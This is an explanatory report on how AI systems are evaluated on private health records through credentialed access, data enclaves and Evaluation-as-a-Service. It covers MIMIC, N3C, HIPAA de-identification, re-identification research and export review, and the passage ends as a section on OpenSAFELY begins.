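# Testing AI systems on sensitive data without sharing the data: credentialed access, data enclaves and Evaluation-as-a-Service

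## Why private data is hard to test on, and three ways to do it

Hospitals, health agencies and research charities hold records that developers would like to test AI systems on, such as discharge notes, intensive-care charts and the online posts of people who later attempted suicide. Privacy law and promises made to the people in the records usually prevent these organisations from handing the records out. Over the past two decades, researchers have worked out arrangements that let outsiders test AI systems on such data anyway. The main difference between them is whether a copy of the data goes to the researcher, the researcher goes to the data, or only the researcher's software does. In each case one organisation, the data steward, holds the data and is responsible for its use.

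Suppose a hospital has 50,000 discharge notes, the free-text summaries that doctors write when a patient goes home. Ten outside teams want to build software that reads a note and predicts readmission, meaning a return to hospital within 30 days. The hospital already knows which patients came back. It could give the teams 40,000 notes with their outcomes as training data, the examples a system learns from, and keep the other 10,000 as a hidden test set, which is used for scoring and which developers cannot see. A contest in which many teams build systems for one problem and an organiser scores them on the same data is called a shared task.

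### Why the teams need the same notes

If each team tested its software on patients from whichever hospital gave it access, one might report 80% accuracy and another 75%, and nobody could tell whether the first had better software or easier cases. *Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment* (MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues, 2021) argues that a field moves fastest when a whole community works on one dataset at the same time. Its example is speech recognition, which grew out of decades of work on shared benchmarks from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

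Health research teams mostly use whatever data they can obtain, and some capable researchers may move to problems where data are easier to get. Others use proxies. Much research on mental health and social media infers a diagnosis from a user's public statement of having one, or infers suicidal thinking from a user's move from Reddit's mental-health forums to its SuicideWatch forum. Such data are plentiful, but a system that predicts who will post in a forum may be poor at predicting who will attempt suicide.

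The test notes have to stay hidden because a team that can see them will, deliberately or not, adjust its software until it does well on those notes. The score then stops predicting how the software would do on next month's patients. A language model's score can be unreliable for the same reason if its training text included the test notes, since the model may recall the answers.

### What stands between the hospital and the ten teams

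In the United States the main legal obstacle is the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, which governs what hospitals, insurers and similar bodies may do with identifiable health information. The US health department, HHS, describes several ways a hospital may release records for research. These include getting written authorisation from each patient, which is hardly feasible for 50,000 past patients, and asking an ethics board to waive that requirement.

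An ethics board (in the US an institutional review board, or IRB) reviews research on people before it starts. In Britain, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, volunteers lead this review, including research experts and members of the public. A US board may grant a waiver only if using the records poses no more than minimal risk to privacy and the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without the identifiable information. To show minimal risk, the researchers need plans to protect the identifiers and to destroy them as early as they can, and must give written assurances that they will not pass the data on.

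Two further routes remove identifying details from the data first. One is a limited data set, which leaves out names and other direct identifiers but may keep details that researchers often need. For example, the limited version of N3C, a US collection of COVID-19 patient records, retains dates of service and ZIP codes (Patrick, Emery and colleagues, *Onboarding, Enclave Access, N3C Team Science*). The hospital may release a limited data set only under a data use agreement (DUA), the contract that sets what a person or institution may do with the data. Under HIPAA, the DUA must state the permitted uses and limit who may receive the data. It must also require recipients to safeguard the data, report any misuse they learn of, hold subcontractors to the same terms, and never identify or contact the patients.

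De-identification goes further. The steward removes enough information that the data no longer identify anyone, and the Privacy Rule then stops applying. HHS accepts two methods in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Under Safe Harbor, the steward deletes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, nearly all places smaller than a state and every part of a date except the year. The steward must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. Under expert determination, a person with the right statistical training judges the risk of identification to be very small and documents why. HHS acknowledges that the risk after either method is "not zero".

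HIPAA does not require the hospital to ask for a contract once the notes are de-identified, but stewards of clinical notes commonly ask for one anyway. In *Balancing Access to Data and Privacy*, Lane and Schur (2009) list what a typical licence for sensitive records contains: a security plan covering location and access, confidentiality pledges, the agreement of the researcher's institution, a review of results, on-site inspections and terms for termination. If ten teams at ten universities apply, the hospital has ten security plans to vet. In the version they published in a health-services journal, Lane and Schur (2010) conclude that privacy legislation had reduced the flow of health data to researchers and added cost and delay.

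Stewards also fear a public scandal. MacAvaney and colleagues cite Samaritans Radar, a 2014 app that a British suicide-prevention charity meant to alert people to worrying tweets by those they followed. It drew a public outcry over privacy. A much larger case came in April 2026, when de-identified data that UK Biobank had released to three research institutions appeared for sale online in China. UK Biobank holds health information on some 500,000 volunteers. According to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026), it blocked researchers' access while its board investigated. A month earlier, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*, it had confirmed that researchers had unintentionally published volunteers' de-identified data dozens of times. The University of Manchester's notice to local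 users, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), describes a staged reopening in December. In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) conclude from the case that vetting researchers before they receive data is not enough, and that the steward must also monitor what happens afterwards.

### Why deleting names does not make a note safe

Two data points can be enough to identify a participant in the leaked Biobank data, according to Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*. In an older case that Lane and Schur retell, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the diagnoses and medication of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, by matching hospital discharge records to the voter roll on birth date, sex and ZIP code. Those three facts are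 enough to single out 87% of Americans.

Free text adds another difficulty, because software has to find the identifiers before it can delete them, and it can miss many. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one neural network trained on a standard collection of annotated notes found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%.

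A medical note still describes a person's life after every name is removed, and that can be enough to identify the patient. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) measured this risk in *DIRI*. They ran the notes of heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York through three de-identification tools. They then trained two neural networks, one to turn a masked note into a list of numbers and the other to do the same for a patient's database entry (birth date, sex, address and so on). Training pushed each note towards the entry of its own patient, so that the program could match a new masked note to the closest entry. Even when the best of the three tools had masked everything it recognised as an identifier, the program chose the right patient for 9% of the notes, in a database of several thousand people. A random guess would be right less than once in a thousand tries.

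The set-up favoured the attacker. The program had learned from other notes at the same hospital with the patients' identities attached, and the researchers had picked notes with a lot of identifying detail. Some of the 9% may also be due to identifiers the tool missed, so the figure does not measure what the medical details alone reveal.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested whether patients could be re-identified from notes that had been scrubbed of identifying details. They scrubbed 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital, and had a language model guess facts about each patient from the remaining text. It got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time, and beat chance on borough, area income, type of insurance, and the year and month of the note. The researchers then looked up everyone who fitted the guesses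 and picked one person at random. At best, this found the right patient for 0.34% of notes, about 37 times the rate from always guessing the most common values. In a collection as large as MIMIC-IV, the biggest set of hospital records open to outside researchers, that would be about 170 patients. The calculation assumes an attacker who holds the hospital's full patient database, which few outsiders would. But a stronger attack might identify more patients, since this one didn't use social media and its model had only 110 million parameters, tiny by 2026 standards.

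Their most troubling result came from having a model guess which borough a patient lives in. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model scored 58.6 when it saw only the diagnosis, 78.4 with the de-identified note and 82.8 with the original note. So most of the signal came from medical and personal details that de-identification leaves in, and the hospital cannot delete those without deleting much of what the ten teams need to predict readmission.

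### Three things to protect, and the Five Safes

A patient whose diagnosis is exposed can lose insurance, a job or a reputation, Lane and Schur note. The test set must also be kept from the model's developers, because even a perfectly anonymous one is spoiled for scoring once they have read it. A company may in turn refuse to hand over its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can run or copy it. The strongest language models are mostly hosted services that run on their owners' computers, and data use agreements (DUAs) often forbid sending notes there, according to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*. A hospital bound by such an agreement will not send its notes to a company that refuses to release its model.

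For the patients' side of this, many stewards use a checklist called the Five Safes. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) traces it to a secure data laboratory at Britain's Office for National Statistics, and according to the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* a range of British health-research environments adopted it in 2020. Put to the imaginary hospital, and adapted from the wording of *The Five Safes*, the framework's own website, the questions are these:

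- Safe projects: is predicting readmission a lawful and sensible use of the notes?
- Safe people: can the hospital trust the members of the ten teams to handle the notes properly?
- Safe settings: does the place where they work prevent misuse and mistakes?
- Safe data: how easily could someone recognise a patient in the notes themselves?
- Safe outputs: could a published result reveal something about a patient?

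A steward can answer each question separately but has to judge the answers together, so a strict setting may make up for notes that are hard to clean. The framework was developed around official statistics, so it is unsurprising that none of its five questions covers keeping a test set or a model secret.

### Three ways to run the contest

Under credentialed access, the hospital de-identifies the notes, checks that each researcher has been trained to handle such data, has them sign a data use agreement (DUA), and lets them download the files. MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, is shared this way. Each team can read the notes in full and work on its own computers with its own tools, and the hospital never sees the teams' models. Patients' privacy depends on the de-identification and the signed agreements, because once ten copies exist, the hospital can't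 monitor them or be sure of getting them back. Downloads also can't keep the test set fully hidden. The hospital can withhold the outcomes for the 10,000 test notes and have the teams send in predictions, but the teams can still read the notes.

A data enclave, called a trusted research environment in Britain, keeps all 50,000 notes in a closed computing environment. The teams log in remotely, read the training notes on screen and build their systems there, as researchers do in N3C. They cannot copy or send anything out themselves. Staff must first check any table, file or code a team wants to take away, a step called export review. The hospital signs one agreement with the enclave's operator, who signs with the teams. MacAvaney and colleagues count this among the main attractions for holders of sensitive data. Since the teams still read patients' notes, the notes must still be de-identified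 and the teams must still promise not to identify anyone. The operator has the teams' software on its machines, and it can lock the test notes away from the teams and do the scoring itself. Teams generally cannot use a commercial lab's hosted model, because the environment has no open connection to the internet.

The enclave improved on an older, clumsier way of bringing researchers to data. At the US Census Bureau's research data centers, Lane and Schur report, researchers had to work in a secure room, show that their project would benefit the Bureau's own programmes, and wait at least six months between the final proposal and the first use of the data. The alternative was a public file from which the agency had removed much of the useful detail. One large federal survey of household income lost much of its value for studying retirement because the public version left out dates of birth.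 NORC's *Enclave Evolution* traces the remote version of the enclave to 2006, when Lane was an economist at NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. Lane and Schur later recommended enclaves for health research in general. They wanted data stewards to replace direct identifiers with codes, show each researcher only the columns the project needs, encrypt the connection, and bind users by contract.

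Evaluation-as-a-Service (EaaS) lets teams test their software on the notes without seeing them. In its most common form, each team develops its software elsewhere, using public notes or a sample the hospital has cleared, and packs it into a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run the same way on another machine. The hospital, or an organiser it trusts, runs the ten containers on the 10,000 test notes and sends back only the scores and perhaps an error message. The test set stays secret as long as the scores don't reveal its contents. The drawbacks are that teams must fix faults in software that runs on text they cannot see, and must leave a working copy of their model on someone else's computer.

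## Credentialed download: how access to MIMIC works

The standard example of credentialed access is MIMIC-III, a database of records from the intensive-care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers over 40,000 patients from 2001 to 2012. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the database with the hospital and distributes it for free through PhysioNet, a website for medical research data that opened in 1999.

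### What the records contain and what the makers removed

*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes data on 38,597 adult patients with 49,785 hospital admissions, and on 7,870 newborns. An adult admission has on average about 4,600 charted observations, such as hourly heart rate and blood pressure, and 380 laboratory results. The database also holds drug records, billing codes, radiology reports, doctors' and nurses' notes, and dates of death, including deaths after discharge. The ethics boards of the hospital and MIT waived the requirement for patient consent because the project did not affect anyone's care and the team had removed identifying information.

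The team removed the 18 identifiers on HIPAA's list, but shifted dates rather than deleting them because an intensive-care record is of little use without timing. A program moved all of each patient's dates into the future by a random offset chosen for that patient, so every stay now falls between 2100 and 2200. This preserved the intervals between events, the time of day, the day of the week and roughly the season. Patients over 89, whose exact age HIPAA treats as identifying, appear to be more than 300 years old. Software searched the notes for identifiers using dictionaries and text patterns, and deleted what it found.

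The successor, MIMIC-IV, covers adults who came to the same hospital's emergency department or intensive-care units between 2008 and 2019. In *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe cleaning the notes more strictly by running two programs, deleting whatever either one flagged, and having people review the results. MIMIC-IV does reveal slightly more about dates. It includes the actual three-year period in which a patient's admissions began, which MIMIC-III concealed, so that researchers can study how treatment changed over time. The current release, version 3.1, holds about 365,000 people and 94,000 intensive-care stays, according to *M3*, a paper on querying the database with language models.

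### From application to download

The MIMIC project's website sets out the procedure, which works like this:

1. The researcher opens a PhysioNet account and gives an institutional affiliation. A university email address helps but is not compulsory.
2. The researcher takes an online course on research with human subjects, which includes the HIPAA rules, and uploads the completion report.
3. The researcher names a reference who can confirm the affiliation. Students and postdocs must name their supervisor, and nobody may name themselves or a fellow student.
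4. PhysioNet's staff check the application and approve or reject it, normally within one to two weeks.
5. The approved researcher signs a data use agreement (DUA) for each dataset. MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, the MIMIC-IV notes and the chest X-rays all need separate signatures.
6. The researcher downloads the files, or queries them on Google's or Amazon's cloud without setting up a database at home.

PhysioNet grants access much faster than the Census Bureau's data centres, partly because it requires less from applicants. They state only the general purpose of their work, and the process includes no review of the study design. Johnson and colleagues describe analysis as "unrestricted" once the researcher has accepted the agreement.

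How quickly applicants get access also depends on a small staff. In June 2026, PhysioNet warned applicants of significant delays because of staffing changes in the research group (*2026 News*, 2026). Downloading the data became easier that November, when approved users gained the ability to sign in once and fetch whole datasets with a typed command, including from a remote server.

### What the researcher promises, and who can check

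PhysioNet's agreement has ten short clauses, written in the first person for one researcher to accept. Nine of them are promises or statements by the researcher:

| The researcher's undertaking | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|
| Not to try to identify any patient or institution | Nobody, unless the researcher reveals it |
| To take care not to disclose identities in publications | Readers of the publication |
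| Not to share access to the data with anyone | Nobody, unless a copy turns up |
| To keep the data physically and electronically secure | At most, the researcher's own institution |
| To report any identifying detail found in the data | Nobody |
| To use the data only for lawful scientific research | Readers, if the work is published |
| To have completed the training | PhysioNet, which receives the proof |
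| To state the general purpose of the work | PhysioNet, which receives the application |
| To publish the code along with any openly published results | Anyone |

PhysioNet can check the paperwork and readers can check what researchers publish, but the promises that protect patients most directly, not to identify anyone and not to pass the data on, are the hardest to check. Unlike the typical licence that Lane and Schur described, the agreement requires no security plan, institutional signature or on-site inspection. The tenth clause lets either side end the agreement at any time, and the researcher's obligations continue afterwards. But no clause requires the researcher to delete the files, so the researcher may still have the data after PhysioNet closes the account.

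In terms of the Five Safes, PhysioNet focuses almost entirely on safe people and safe data, and trusts researchers to keep the setting and outputs safe.

### Shared code and a shared benchmark

Because every team holds the same MIMIC-III files, a program that one team writes will run for all the others. The makers of MIMIC-III started a public code repository with scripts for common calculations, such as how severely ill a patient was or how long they were on a ventilator. Universities including Stanford, Columbia and Georgia Tech have built courses on the data. ICT&health's *How PhysioNet helped transform global health research* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 publications cited PhysioNet as a whole in 2025 alone, and that it has users in more than 180 countries.

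Researchers can also share a standard test as public code, without handing out any patient data. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) came with public scripts that turn the raw MIMIC-III files into four prediction tasks. Anyone with access to MIMIC-III can run the scripts and get the same training and test cases.

The scripts first drop patients under 18. They also drop any hospital admission with more than one intensive-care stay or a transfer between units, because it would be unclear which stay an outcome belonged to. That leaves 42,276 stays by 33,798 patients. For each stay, the scripts keep 17 measurements, including heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and temperature. They then set aside 15% of the patients (5,070) as the test set. Splitting by patient prevents a model from training on one of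 a person's stays and being tested on another, which would give it an unfair advantage.

| Task | When the model predicts | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the patient die in hospital? | Once, after 48 hours | 17,903 | 3,236 |
| Will the patient die within the next 24 hours? | Every hour | 2,908,414 | 523,208 |
| How much longer will the patient stay? | Every hour | 2,925,434 | 525,912 |
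| Which of 25 conditions does the patient have? | Once, from the whole stay | 35,621 | 6,281 |

The researchers compared two kinds of model. Logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, used 714 summary figures per patient, such as the lowest blood pressure in the first quarter of the stay. The LSTM, a neural network commonly used for such data at the time, read the measurements in order. They scored most tasks by the percentage of the time a model gave a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

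The neural networks beat the simple formula on all four tasks. For predicting deaths in hospital, though, the leads of three of the six networks could be due to chance, because that task has the smallest test set. The best network averaged 78 across the 25 conditions, with scores ranging from 68 for high blood pressure to 91 for acute stroke and similar events. The best model for predicting death within 24 hours also scored 91, but it gave no warning for a few patients even in their final hour.

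The team's model scored 84 at predicting, from the first 24 hours, which patients would stay longer than a week. Another group had reported slightly higher scores, 86 and 85, for the same prediction on two larger private datasets. Outsiders can rerun only the test behind the 84, because it used open data.

### How far others could reproduce published results

Having the same files was not enough to reproduce published work on MIMIC. In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), who had all helped to make the database, tried to reproduce studies from the descriptions in the papers. They collected 28 studies, with 38 experiments in total, that predicted patients' deaths. For each experiment, they applied the paper's criteria for including patients, extracted that group from MIMIC-III, and compared its size with the number in the paper.

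In half of the experiments, the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. In the worst case, the paper reported 10,202 patients and the rebuilt group had 21,969. Most of the reasons were mundane, such as authors not stating the minimum length of stay or how they handled readmitted patients. Several studies of death within a year reported death rates far below the rebuilt ones, probably because their authors had excluded patients who died in hospital and thought this too obvious to mention. One of the closest matches, 10,066 patients against 10,696, was for a study described in detail in a doctoral thesis.

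Johnson, Pollard and Mark then trained two standard models on each rebuilt group, using a simple set of measurements and no fine-tuning. The better one, which combines many small decision trees, scored higher than the published model in 32 of the 38 experiments. The rebuilt groups of patients differed from the original ones, so some of the gap must come from easier cases. This makes the result weaker evidence against the published models than it first appears.

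Even among people with identical files, it was hard to tell a better model from patients whose outcomes were easier to predict. In the case of the benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues, an early version scored 86 on hospital deaths and the rebuilt version scored 94. But the benchmark includes only patients who stayed at least 48 hours, about 21,000 stays, while the rebuilt group had no such rule and included 45,493. The rebuilt group would therefore have included patients who died within 48 hours, and their last measurements would make the outcome easy to predict.

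Shared scripts solve this if researchers use them. The review *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) still calls reproducibility a critical issue, although PhysioNet requires researchers to share their code. Researchers typically write their own code for each project to extract patients from the tables, and others have had trouble matching published results exactly.

### The weak points of lending out copies

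Once a researcher has downloaded the files, only the contract protects them. MIMIC could therefore leak as UK Biobank's data did, and the attack by Jiang and colleagues suggests that de-identification would reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

For testing AI systems, the larger problem is that every user has the test answers. The benchmark's scripts write the test set and its outcomes to the user's disk, and Harutyunyan and colleagues could only encourage people to use it as rarely as possible. A team could try fifty versions of a model and report the one with the best test score without breaking the agreement, and nobody else would know. Readers also cannot tell whether a language model was trained on the test notes. PhysioNet avoids this problem in its own annual contest by having teams submit software.

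Years of competition on one public test set also distort what researchers work on. *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (2022) describes this for software that predicts a hospital's billing codes from discharge summaries, a task usually tested on MIMIC-III. The review raises the concern that researchers keep redesigning neural networks for small leaderboard gains and neglect whether the data justify the effort. MIMIC-III's notes are all in English, and its codes reflect American practice up to 2012.

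MIMIC's data also come from a single hospital. In the journal version of the benchmark paper, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2019) caution that data from one hospital's record system may contain systematic biases, and leave open how well their models would do elsewhere. Testing on MIMIC-IV would not settle this, since it comes from the same hospital. It would not be an entirely new test either, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both cover that hospital's intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2012.

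A researcher can check a model against other intensive-care collections. Johnson and colleagues list several, including eICU, which has about 200,000 stays from 208 American hospitals, and single-centre collections from Amsterdam, Bern and a children's hospital in China's Zhejiang province. A model that does well on MIMIC but badly on eICU has probably learned patterns specific to the Boston hospital where MIMIC's data was collected.

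Easy access has recently caused another problem. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts for sale. They counted publications on 36 health datasets, used the counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast those for 2023 to 2025, and flagged datasets whose 2025 count was well above the forecast. MIMIC was one of the nine flagged. Papers on it rose 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, compared with 1.4-fold for genomics papers, the comparison group. The titles of MIMIC papers also became more alike, with the share containing "MIMIC-IV" rising from 8% to 29%.

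This evidence is indirect, because the researchers analysed counts, titles and authors' countries and did not judge individual papers. MIMIC-IV was also new in those years, which would have drawn honest researchers too. Still, an applicant to PhysioNet only has to take a course, give a reference and state a general purpose, and none of these would stop someone who wants to run the same analysis on a hundred combinations of variables. Spick and colleagues conclude that permissive access makes this kind of exploitation easy.

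### The case for openness

MIMIC's makers argue that open data let others reproduce and improve clinical studies in ways that would otherwise be impossible. The best evidence for this is the list of mistakes outsiders have found.

Some errors were in the database itself. In the release notes to *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (2016), Johnson, Pollard and Mark thank a user who noticed that one observation was linked to two different stays, an error that affected 80 hospital admissions. Another user found that certain blood-cell counts mixed percentages with absolute numbers. A model trained on those counts would have learned false patterns, and its developers might never have found the cause.

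Other errors were in the answers that models are scored against. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, compared the billing codes in MIMIC-III with the discharge summaries they were supposed to reflect. The most frequent codes were missing in up to 35% of the cases where they belonged, so a model that correctly identifies one of these missing diagnoses loses points. Finding this problem required reading the notes, because a score alone would not have revealed it.

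Researchers also made a third group of mistakes, in scoring. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023) reran the leading billing-code models under identical conditions. Several had looked worse than they were because their developers had chosen poor settings or split the data badly. Earlier papers had also miscalculated a standard measure that gives rare codes as much weight as common ones, and correcting it doubled the scores. All the models still struggled with rare codes.

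These are strong examples of how openness helps people find bad labels and arithmetic errors, although the scoring error became known only seven years after the data was released. But openness doesn't protect patients' privacy or the secrecy of the test set, and every additional copy weakens both.

### Rules added since 2023

The agreement bans sharing access with anyone else but does not mention online services. After researchers asked whether they could paste notes into a chatbot, PhysioNet explained in *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (April 2023) that sending the data to ChatGPT, or to OpenAI through its API, counts as sharing with a third party and breaks the agreement. PhysioNet suggested other ways to use similar models, including Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services and Anthropic's Claude. Researchers using Microsoft's service had to opt out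 of having its staff review their data.

By September 2025, PhysioNet had become more cautious. Its *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommended running models on the researcher's own machines and no longer suggested any provider. Anyone who uses a cloud service must make sure that it stores nothing, does not train on the data and lets no employee read them. PhysioNet added that a provider's promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because of internal logging and caching, and that researchers should not use a service if they cannot fully verify what it does.

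A strict reading of that requirement rules out most hosted models, because a university researcher can't inspect a company's logs, while a loose reading permits any service with the right settings. PhysioNet acknowledges that it can't verify providers' practices either, so individual researchers have to decide for themselves, as they do with most of the agreement. This problem doesn't arise with models a team can download, but if a model is available only as a hosted service, the team has to trust the provider or leave the model out of the comparison.

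Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), researchers should treat any dataset or model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original data. The guidelines cover models because a trained model can sometimes reveal parts of its training data. The billing-code study of 2023 released its trained models along with its code, a year before the guidelines. A team repeating the study today could still publish the code anywhere, but should put the models behind PhysioNet's application process.

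The US government has since restricted who may apply. PhysioNet depends on federal research money, and in March 2025 it announced that the National Institutes of Health was reviewing the repository for possible changes to comply with the administration's directives (PhysioNet, *2025 News*, 2025). In July, PhysioNet began to apply a Justice Department rule that restricts Americans from transferring large amounts of sensitive personal data, including health data, to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

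According to PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025), the site now blocks some controlled-access datasets for anyone who connects from an internet address in those countries, has an affiliation there, or meets the rule's definition of a "covered person". PhysioNet said that this was a legal obligation and not a judgement on anyone's research. The block doesn't affect copies that people in those countries had already downloaded.

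The block may affect many researchers. Across the nine datasets that Spick and colleagues flagged, the share of papers from China rose from 27% in 2022 to 45% in 2025, though the figure for MIMIC alone could differ. The block also ends an ambition of PhysioNet's co-founder Roger Mark, who died in July 2026. He had said in 2017 that data should be available to "essentially the entire world community of research people".

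From January to early November 2026, PhysioNet announced no further rules on language models or on who may apply. It had the backlog of applications to deal with, and its website had slowed by October as demand for data grew. The staff were moving the site to new infrastructure.

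## Data enclaves: how researchers work inside N3C and similar environments

In a data enclave, the records stay on systems the steward controls, so closing a researcher's account ends that person's access. The main American example for medical records is N3C, the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative. NCATS, a centre within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), is its steward and opened it in 2020 as a collection of COVID-19 records.

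Hospitals send N3C their patients' records as a limited data set under a data transfer agreement, and an NIH ethics board waived the need for patients' consent. Hospitals store records differently, so N3C converts them into one common format, which lets a program written for one hospital's patients run on every hospital's records. Sidky (2025), in *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative*, counted 96 institutions that had signed the original transfer agreement, 76 of which later signed an extension.

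The collection had 15 million patients in 2022, according to HealthTech (2022). The National Library of Medicine's *N3C COVID* describes a later release with 22,854,489 patients, over 60 times as many as in MIMIC-IV. This release covers roughly mid-2017 to January 2025, and for each COVID-19 patient N3C aims to include two others for comparison. The records are mainly structured entries such as diagnoses, laboratory results, drugs and procedures. N3C is therefore better suited to testing models that predict outcomes from such entries than models that read doctors' notes.

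### Three versions of the data

N3C was designed to offer the data at three levels of detail. This table combines NCATS's *N3C Enclave Data Overview* with the users' guide by O’Neil and Deacy, in *Getting & Managing Data Access*:

| Level | What it contains | Who may use it | Required beyond an account, security training and an approved request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Artificial records that resemble the real ones statistically | Researchers in the US and abroad, and citizen scientists | Nothing |
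| De-identified | Real records, with dates shifted by up to 180 days and ZIP codes cut to three digits | Researchers in the US and abroad | Training in research on human subjects |
| Limited data set | Real records with dates of service and, for most areas, full ZIP codes | Researchers at US institutions | The same training, and a letter from the researcher's own ethics board |

As in MIMIC, shifting the dates preserves the intervals between one patient's events. But a team using the de-identified level cannot tell whether a patient fell ill during the Delta wave. To find out, it needs the limited data set. An enclave's main benefit to researchers is access to more detailed data, such as exact dates and ZIP codes, which PhysioNet could not safely let thousands of people download.

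O'Neil and Deacy list the synthetic level as no longer available, although NCATS's own overview still included it in July 2025. Synthetic records let newcomers learn the tables and debug programs without seeing real patients' data. They make a poor test set because they contain only the patterns that the generating program reproduced, so a model would get no credit for learning a real but subtle relationship that the program missed. For teaching, N3C now has a separate area with 500,000 simulated patients, according to NCATS's *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C)*.

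### One project from agreement to analysis

Suppose one of the ten teams in the readmission contest, a professor and a postdoc at an American university, wants to know whether its model also works on COVID-19 patients from dozens of hospitals. N3C used the procedure below until 2025 and still uses most of it.

An official with authority to bind the whole university must first sign a data use agreement (DUA) with NCATS. The agreement lasts five years and covers everyone who works at the university, so it is the university that is responsible for what its staff do, unlike under PhysioNet's agreement.

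The professor and the postdoc then register through the university's login system. According to Patrick and colleagues, each needs a personal researcher number and has to take a 60- to 90-minute NIH security course. They must also have completed training in human subjects research within the past three years.

Next the professor files a data use request with the project's title and abstract, the level of data it needs and the reasons for needing that level. N3C publishes the title and abstract, but only the data access committee, which consists of federal staff, reads the reasons. If the professor asks for the limited data set without needing exact dates or full ZIP codes, the committee rejects the request or approves the de-identified level instead. The postdoc files a matching request to join. The committee decides most requests within two weeks.

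This adds a check on safe projects, one of the Five Safes. N3C judges whether the question justifies using the data, but it does not assess the quality of the readmission model.

After approval, N3C creates a workspace for the project and connects the approved tables to it. O'Neil and Deacy explain that the permission belongs to the workspace, not the person. A researcher with one project on the limited data set and another on the de-identified data cannot move files between the two workspaces, and so cannot pass exact dates to colleagues who lack approval to see them.

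The team now writes and runs programs in a web browser, using languages such as Python and R, and can look at individual patients' rows. Approval lasts a year, after which both researchers must renew it. N3C regularly adds and corrects data, so it issues the data in numbered releases. In *Publishing and Sharing Your Work*, McMurry, Harper and colleagues advise researchers to tie each analysis to one release, because the same program may give a different answer on a later one.

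### Getting the results out

A team that wants to download its model's scores from N3C needs approval for every table, figure and log, even for a copy on a private hard drive. The researcher takes a short quiz on the rules and submits a request. Software scans the material for identifiers and dates, and then a member of staff checks by hand that it contains no data on individual patients. N3C then makes a read-only copy to download, so that nobody can alter the file after the check. By 2026 this typically took three to seven working days. A separate committee reads every manuscript before the authors send it to a journal.

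The main numerical rule in *N3C Results Download Policy* (Chute, Suver and colleagues, 2023) is that no published figure may describe fewer than 20 people, unless the figure is zero. Hiding the small number is often not enough. If a table gives 500 patients in total, 290 women, 198 men and "<20" others, a reader can subtract to find that there are 12 others. N3C has the researcher change some of the remaining numbers by up to five, so that subtraction no longer gives the true number. A researcher with a good scientific reason can appeal to have the limit lowered to ten, but no lower.

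An overall accuracy score for thousands of patients passes this review easily, but the details that would explain the score are harder to export. The team isn't allowed to remove individual cases that the model got wrong or report exact error counts for small groups, such as patients with a rare disease. It can study those cases inside the enclave, but readers have to trust its account of what it found.

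The review also has gaps because N3C does not check code before it leaves the enclave. Researchers have to make sure themselves that they have not typed any patient information into it. The 2023 policy treats machine-learning models the same way and lets researchers export them without prior approval if they contain none. This rule is generous, since a researcher may have no easy way to tell whether a model has retained patient data. PhysioNet is stricter about models, even though it lets people download the records.

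The platform also made it technically possible to download images without approval, and N3C relied on inspecting a random sample of the logged downloads. Software cannot stop someone from photographing a screen, so the agreement forbids it. An enclave makes mass copying much harder than credentialed access does, but it still depends on researchers' promises not to copy what they can see.

### OpenSAFELY: analysis without seeing a record

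OpenSAFELY removes that dependence by not showing researchers any patient's record. Researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute and their partners built it for the English health service in 2020, and it covers the family-doctor records of about 58 million people. The records stay in the data centres of the two companies that supply most English practices' software. Family doctors record nearly all diagnoses and prescriptions as codes, so OpenSAFELY can work without their free-text notes.

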